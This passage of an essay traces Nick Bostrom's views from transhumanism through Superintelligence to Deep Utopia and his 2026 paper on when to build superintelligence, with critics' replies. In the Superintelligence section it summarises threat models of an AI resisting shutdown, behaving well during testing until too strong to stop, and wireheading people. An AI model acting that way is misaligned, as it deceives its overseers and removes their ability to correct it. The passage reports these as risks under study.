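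The early agenda may make Bostrom look more single-minded about enhancement than he was. The institute had only three salaried researchers besides him, and Sandberg recalls that they sometimes had to study less relevant topics to pay the bills. Some of the enhancement research may therefore reflect what funders would support. Bostrom also did not abandon the subject altogether. In 2014, the year of *Superintelligence*, he and Carl Shulman published a paper on selecting embryos for intelligence. Sandberg also says that the staff were generally optimistic that humanity, if it survived, could develop into "wondrous and desirable posthumanities". He was Bostrom's colleague for eighteen years and admits that his history is not unbiased. But the reasons he gives for the shift away from enhancement are about urgency, and he does not say that anyone had stopped wanting a posthuman future.

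Bostrom's public reputation changed more than his opinions seem to have. According to the Qualia Computing post, whose author admires the letter, 15 of the top 20 YouTube results for Bostrom's name were about AI safety or superintelligence. Only one, an animation of the dragon fable, was about his other transhumanist work.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares humanity to children playing with a bomb. He warns that an AI that can improve itself might quite suddenly become far more capable than people, which could let the first such system shape the future to suit its goals. He argues that great intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, so nothing guarantees that the system would value human lives. Almost any goal would also give it reasons to acquire resources and to stop people from switching it off. Good behaviour during testing might prove little, since a clever system with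 bad goals would have reason to behave well until it was too strong to stop.

Bostrom had become much more pessimistic about the problem since February 1999, when he thought that unintended consequences could be avoided "easily" by making a superintelligence want to interpret its values as its creators had meant them. In *Superintelligence*, he imagines an AI with the goal of making people happy, which it achieves by implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. The AI may know that its programmers meant something else, but that gives it no reason to stop, because its goal is to make people happy, not to do what its programmers meant. Bostrom still hoped that a superintelligence could be made to work out what people would want on reflection, but he now regarded giving it that goal as an unsolved problem.

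He also expresses hope in the book. He estimates that the resources within our reach, which he calls humanity's cosmic endowment, could support at least 10⁵⁸ human lives. He imagines one teardrop of joy for each life and says the tears would fill the Earth's oceans over and over, an image very close to the overflowing rivers of "Letter from Utopia". He also repeats his 2003 distinction between the two views of speed, and adds that from an impersonal point of view slower progress has the advantage of leaving more time to learn how to control a superintelligence.

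In the closing sentence he describes the main moral priority, "at least from an impersonal and secular perspective", as reducing existential risk and reaching a future that makes "compassionate and jubilant use of humanity's cosmic endowment". Few readers seem to have noticed the qualification. The hope is part of his argument, because the size of the endowment is his reason for putting safety so far ahead of speed.

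### Was he too cautious or too utopian?

Steve Fuller, a professor of social epistemology at the University of Warwick, wrote the essay that calls Bostrom's idea of existential risk "un-transhumanist", according to Singularity Weblog's *Prof. Steve Fuller on Transhumanism*. The IEET published it in September 2015, and it also appeared on the Lifeboat Foundation blog. Fuller's model is the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn, who asked how society would rebuild after a nuclear war. Fuller credits such planning with useful inventions, including the internet, even though the war never came. He wants transhumanists to treat catastrophe similarly, as a chance to extend human abilities in changed circumstances. In a follow-up for the IEET in March 2016, he grants that Bostrom does not want to stop AI research, but thinks that talk of existential risk has encouraged others to consider stopping it.

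The best reply is that only survivors can take advantage of a catastrophe. Kahn's example, a war that killed a quarter or half of humanity, would be endurable in Bostrom's terms if people could recover from it, and his theory allows planning for the aftermath. Fuller's objection works against existential risks themselves only if such risks hardly exist, and in 2016 he argued that humans were not powerful enough to build something that could kill everyone. This is a disagreement about facts, and a transhumanist could take either side. Fuller is less convincing when he says that Bostrom refuses to consider that being human might not depend on having a human body, since Bostrom had discussed uploaded minds in *Existential Risks* and recommended moving to "more durable" media in "Letter from Utopia".

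Transhumanists later had a version of the same dispute among themselves. Max More, the founder of extropianism, contrasted existential risk with "existential opportunity" in an article. Wood (2023), in *The rise of AI*, objected that More seemed to leave only two choices, stopping advanced AI or hurrying towards it. Bostrom had been looking for a third option since the FAQ, by trying to change the order in which technologies arrive.

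Other critics make nearly the opposite complaint to Fuller's. Schuster and Woods, in *Calamity Theory* (2021), argue that the study of existential risk combines utilitarian ethics and risk analysis with advocacy of a transhuman future, and they devote their conclusion to "Letter from Utopia". Cremer and Kemp, in *Democratising Risk*, which first circulated in 2021, call this approach "techno-utopian". They object that it defines existential catastrophe as the loss of an enormous amount of future value, and that most people don't share the values behind that definition. They also worry that it could be used to justify exceptional actions. Bostrom's remarks in 2002 about pre-emptive attacks give this worry some basis.

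Schuster and Woods also complain that the field treats genocide as less important than extinction, according to The Good Robot's *Transhumanism and Existential Risk with Josh Schuster and Derek Woods*. Bostrom had written that, for humankind as a whole, even the world wars were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". In the same sentence he called such events tragic for the people affected, but he did rank them as less important than extinction.

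A defender can answer that nobody needs a theory of utopia to oppose extinction. Most people would want to prevent an engineered plague that killed everyone, whatever they thought of posthumans. This is a good reply for bangs, and it justifies much of the practical work on pathogens and nuclear weapons. It doesn't help with crunches, or with the claim that reducing existential risk should come before every other goal. Bostrom himself concluded in 2003 that this priority is less absolute for someone who counts only present people and expects none of them to live to see the colonised universe. The critics are right that his definition of existential risk includes an idea of utopia, though he was always open about this.

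That makes it difficult to see his turn to risk as a departure from transhumanism. Gleiberman, in *Effective Altruism*, suggests less flatteringly that the movement turned its optimism into a concern with safety as part of a strategy to make transhumanism respectable. Some of Bostrom's colleagues may well have found risk easier to discuss in public than immortality. But he was already arguing about AI and extinction in 1998 and 1999 on a mailing list of fellow transhumanists, who didn't need to be convinced that transhumanism was respectable. Five years before *Superintelligence* came out, Torres (2009) complained in *Rational Capitulationism* that the same intellectuals were responsible for both the growing literature on existential risk and some "rather implausibly utopian visions of the future".

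## 2015–2026: Deep Utopia and the paper on when to build superintelligence

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), published five years after *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. He suggests that one ball may be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He thinks that surviving such a discovery might take worldwide surveillance and much stronger global governance. He discussed the hypothesis again in 2024, in an interview about *Deep Utopia* for the podcast Clearer Thinking. The Cognitive Revolution also carried the interview, in its episode *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom*.

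Around the time of the 2019 paper, an interviewer asked Bostrom whether he was an optimist or a pessimist about superintelligence. "You could put me down as a frightened optimist," he replied in IAI's *A Frightened Optimist On The Future of Humanity*. He said he resisted choosing between naive hope and naive despondency.

Bostrom was also thinking about the side effects of alarm about AI. In an interview from January 2021 or earlier, he said that AI developers and AI safety researchers needed to be on the same side, because developers who felt they were being cast as villains might band together and deny that there was any risk. He had held a version of his worry about excessive fear for at least two years before reporters treated it as news in late 2023.

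### A world with nothing left to do

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom sets aside his earlier fears, without arguing that they were mistaken, by asking us to suppose that people develop superintelligence safely and ethically and make good use of it. He calls the challenge that remains "not technological but philosophical and spiritual". The book is therefore about how good the best future could be. It contains no argument that such a future is likely or that we should hurry towards it.

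In a solved world, nobody would have a job. Bostrom thinks this obvious problem is the easy part, since rich people and retired people often live well without one. But leisure also involves a lot of effort that serves a further purpose. People jog to stay fit, but a pill could keep them fit. Parents teach their children to read, but a machine could teach them better. Bostrom calls this condition "post-instrumental" because nobody needs to make an effort to get anything. On the book's web page, he asks what a greyhound would do with the mechanical lure if it caught it.

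Human nature would also be malleable. People who could redesign their brains need never feel bored, but they would also lose the reasons for effort that come from human weakness. Someone who could install patience or a knowledge of Greek would not need to practise either.

Bostrom answers that several good things in life don't require anyone to be useful. He thinks pleasure deserves more credit than philosophers usually give it, and that a life of immense enjoyment would already have a lot of value. People could enjoy beauty or understanding something true, so their enjoyment need not be empty. They could also pursue activities for their own sake.

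He suggests that people who still want a purpose make one. He discussed the example of golf with the writer Robert Wright in NonZero Newsletter (2024). A golfer adopts the goal of getting a ball into a hole and accepts a rule against carrying it there. A robot could put the ball in the hole more efficiently, but then the golfer would not have played golf. People in utopia could invent much longer and more absorbing games, and could alter themselves to care intensely about the result.

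This answer seems to me too easy to be fully satisfying, because a player who can switch off the wish to win at any time may suspect that nothing is at stake.

Purposes that come from other people avoid this difficulty. If a friend wants you to remember her birthday yourself, or a tradition requires human beings to perform a ceremony, a machine cannot do it for you. Bostrom came close to this point in 2001 with his example of love. He also hopes that "quiet" values, a topic of the Clearer Thinking interview, would matter more once urgent needs no longer drowned them out.

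A reviewer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objected that the book's conclusions are unclear. This is partly because Bostrom presents much of the argument as lectures by a fictional version of himself, with students who interrupt and stories about a fox and a space heater, so it is often hard to tell which answers he endorses and how strongly. For example, he doesn't firmly say whether golf and ceremonies would be enough.

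That uncertainty separates the book from his earlier utopian writing. In "Letter from Utopia", the future self gives readers a purpose by urging them to build utopia, but Bostrom writes little about what anyone would need to do after arriving. In the FAQ, he treated boredom as a fault that engineers could fix. In *Deep Utopia*, he assumes the engineers have succeeded and makes the loss of purpose the central problem. He is still hopeful about utopia, but he finds more to worry about in it than he did in 2003.

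### Surgery or Russian roulette

*Deep Utopia* leaves out the question of speed, which Bostrom takes up in a later working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will soon die without it, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and almost everyone now alive will be dead within decades if nothing changes. Bostrom replies to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

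His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that if superintelligence goes well, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. At that risk, people would live about 1,400 more years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007). If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everybody at once, life expectancy with a launch is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years. This is more than 40 years whenever *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

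International Business Times UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026) presented the 1,400-year life expectancy as something AI might achieve. In the paper it is an assumption, and the break-even risk of 97 per cent depends on it. Bostrom also considers a case in which superintelligence raises remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, which lowers the break-even risk to one in three (1 − 40/60).

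Nobody has to choose between now and never, so his next model allows for waiting. About 2.5 per cent of people die in each year of delay (1/40), while safety work cuts the remaining risk of catastrophe by a fixed fraction. His formula gives these best delays:

| Risk if launched today | Safety work cuts it by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | launch now | 8 months | 15 months |
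| 50% | launch now | 9 years | 20 months |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 23 months |

In the middle row, a year of slow progress raises the chance of a safe launch from 50 to 50.5 per cent. But 2.5 per cent of people die during that year, so the average person's chance of living to enjoy a safe launch falls to about 49 per cent. With progress of 10 per cent a year, the same wait raises that chance to about 54 per cent, so waiting is worthwhile. After about nine years the risk is down to 19 per cent, and waiting another year would lower the average person's chance. When progress is very fast, less than two years of work removes almost all the danger.

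Other assumptions move these dates without changing the general pattern. With a 50 per cent risk and progress of 10 per cent a year, the best delay grows from about nine years to eleven if people care 3 per cent less about each successive year, because the distant centuries are worth less to them. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, the delay falls to about seven. Bostrom then allows for people valuing extra years less when they already have many. Few of us, for example, would accept a coin flip between doubling our remaining lifespan and dying immediately. Allowing for this lengthens the best delays somewhat.

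He also considers giving priority to the worst off, which shortens the delay before building superintelligence, since the old and the sick have the least time to wait. He rejects the view that about seventy years fill a person's "cup" of life, so that further years add little. He thinks people who hold this view confuse age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. He had taken the same position in "Letter from Utopia".

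### Why move fast and then pause

In the fuller models, Bostrom divides the wait into two phases. Until AGI exists, safety researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which of their methods will carry over. After developers build it but before they release it widely, researchers can examine the real system, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. He expects very rapid safety progress for some weeks or months, fairly fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns.

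Suppose, with invented numbers, that a finished system has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone and that six months of work would halve it. Pausing for those six months lowers the risk by ten percentage points, while just over 1 per cent of people die waiting. If another year would lower the risk only from 10 to 9.5 per cent, the extra wait does more harm than good, because 2.5 per cent of people would die during it. In many of Bostrom's scenarios the best pause therefore lasts months or a few years, an approach he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

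He also adds safety tests to the model. A riskier system is more likely to fail each test, so the best policy is to launch soon after repeated passes and keep working after repeated failures. The tests can't reliably distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. They help only if the people in charge are willing to let the results change their decision.

The more controversial result, about the first phase, is that it would often be best for existing people to reach AGI sooner than they otherwise would, if decision-makers could speed up its development as well as choose the length of the pause. The advice to hurry therefore depends on whether anyone can actually pause at the end of that phase. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading developer using its lead to take extra precautions, but he admits that any current lead is only a few months. Developers who followed the first half of his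 slogan and then found that competition ruled out the second would have given up safety work for nothing.

He lists many ways a pause could go wrong, including coming too early, driving development into secret military programmes, or becoming a permanent ban. A permanent ban would be the crunch he had feared since 2002. He also writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply" any particular policy.

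### Whose lives count

All these models are person-affecting, so they leave out everyone who might live later. Bostrom has now done the calculation he left undone in "Astronomical Waste", but he leaves the impersonal version for future work.

That omission greatly changes the best time to launch. In the earlier case with a 50 per cent risk and progress of 10 per cent a year, existing people do best by launching after about nine years, at a risk of 19 per cent. If future generations matter so much that only avoiding extinction counts, and other dangers have a 0.1 per cent chance of ending humanity each year, it would be best to wait about 38 years, until the risk from superintelligence was below 1 per cent.

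In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström accuses Bostrom of arguing for accelerationism, the view that AI development should go faster. Häggström counts Bostrom among the thinkers who have most influenced him on AI, and the paper shocked him. He grants that Bostrom still considers extinction "plausible and substantially likely", but objects that Bostrom accepts the gamble anyway. He also argues that the paper's restriction to existing people works as "a kind of deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom attribute any reckless conclusion to the assumptions even though he chose which assumptions to publish first.

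Häggström also points out that in some of the models, an immediate launch is the best choice even at a 95 per cent risk. In the basic timing model, this happens only if safety work makes almost no progress, cutting the risk by less than about 0.06 per cent a year. His objection about consent is harder to answer. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population, and Bostrom doesn't discuss consent in the paper. The surgery comparison hides two differences, since a heart patient decides whether to have the operation and risks only one life.

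Häggström has objected to Bostrom's arithmetic before, when it favoured caution rather than speed. In a 2016 book he was uneasy about politicians taking literally Bostrom's claim that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth more than a hundred million lives. He seems to distrust any policy that follows from a single theory of value.

Readers on the forum LessWrong, where Bostrom posted the paper, made similar objections to its moral standpoint. Some thought it monstrous to treat extinction as no worse than the deaths of the people now alive, and pointed out that existing people care about their descendants and about humanity's future. One reader noted that the simple model does not distinguish between a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies and the certain death of 97 per cent of people, so long as the survivors get their 1,400 years. Most people would find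 the certain death of 97 per cent appalling, and the risk of extinction is worse still for anyone who cares at all about future generations.

Bostrom replied that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, and that working out what each part implies is useful. He had done the same for the impersonal view in his earlier papers. He also denied that the simple model shows a 97 per cent risk to be acceptable, since it shows only what would increase life expectancy.

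This is a good defence of writing the paper, whose subtitle does mention "existing people", but a weaker defence of how he wrote it. A hurried policymaker is likely to remember the surgery comparison and the harbour slogan, which Bostrom states without repeating the condition they depend on. But the paper can't show that he now prefers speed all things considered, because he says he has not done that calculation.

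### Bostrom's own account

Bostrom told WIRED in 2024 that he had turned to utopia because the leading laboratories and politicians were now giving the dangers of AI much more attention, while thinking about what would follow success was still superficial. This fits Sandberg's description of how the Future of Humanity Institute chose neglected topics and then moved on. The Decoder's *AGI could end humanity in more subtle ways*, a report on the interview, says that he remained optimistic and found the discussion of existential risk "all over the place".

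Interviewers kept returning to the question of whether Bostrom had changed his mind. Wright's conversation with him for NonZero Newsletter in July 2024 has a segment called "Has Nick flipped on AI doom?" In September 2025, Futurism's *Philosopher's Groan* called him a "fretful optimist" and quoted him as saying that "the goal is full unemployment". In May 2026 he was calling himself a "fretful optimist", which is hardly different from the "frightened optimist" of 2019. That same month, The Most Interesting Thing in AI released a podcast episode, *AI Utopia or Catastrophe?* (2026), with a description saying he believes we should keep building "even at the risk of annihilation". That wording is the podcast's, and it omits the pause.

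In a November 2026 interview with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), Bostrom denied that *Deep Utopia* reflected a change in his views on risk, and he supported temporary pauses for safety. The firm's founders are prominent opponents of slowing AI down, so he was probably not saying this to please his hosts.

Even so, a person's account of their own consistency is weak evidence. People tend to remember their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they were, and someone famous for a warning has a reason to avoid appearing to abandon it. Bostrom's denial is also fairly narrow, since he could have kept the same view of the risk and still come to give more weight to the people who will die waiting for superintelligence.
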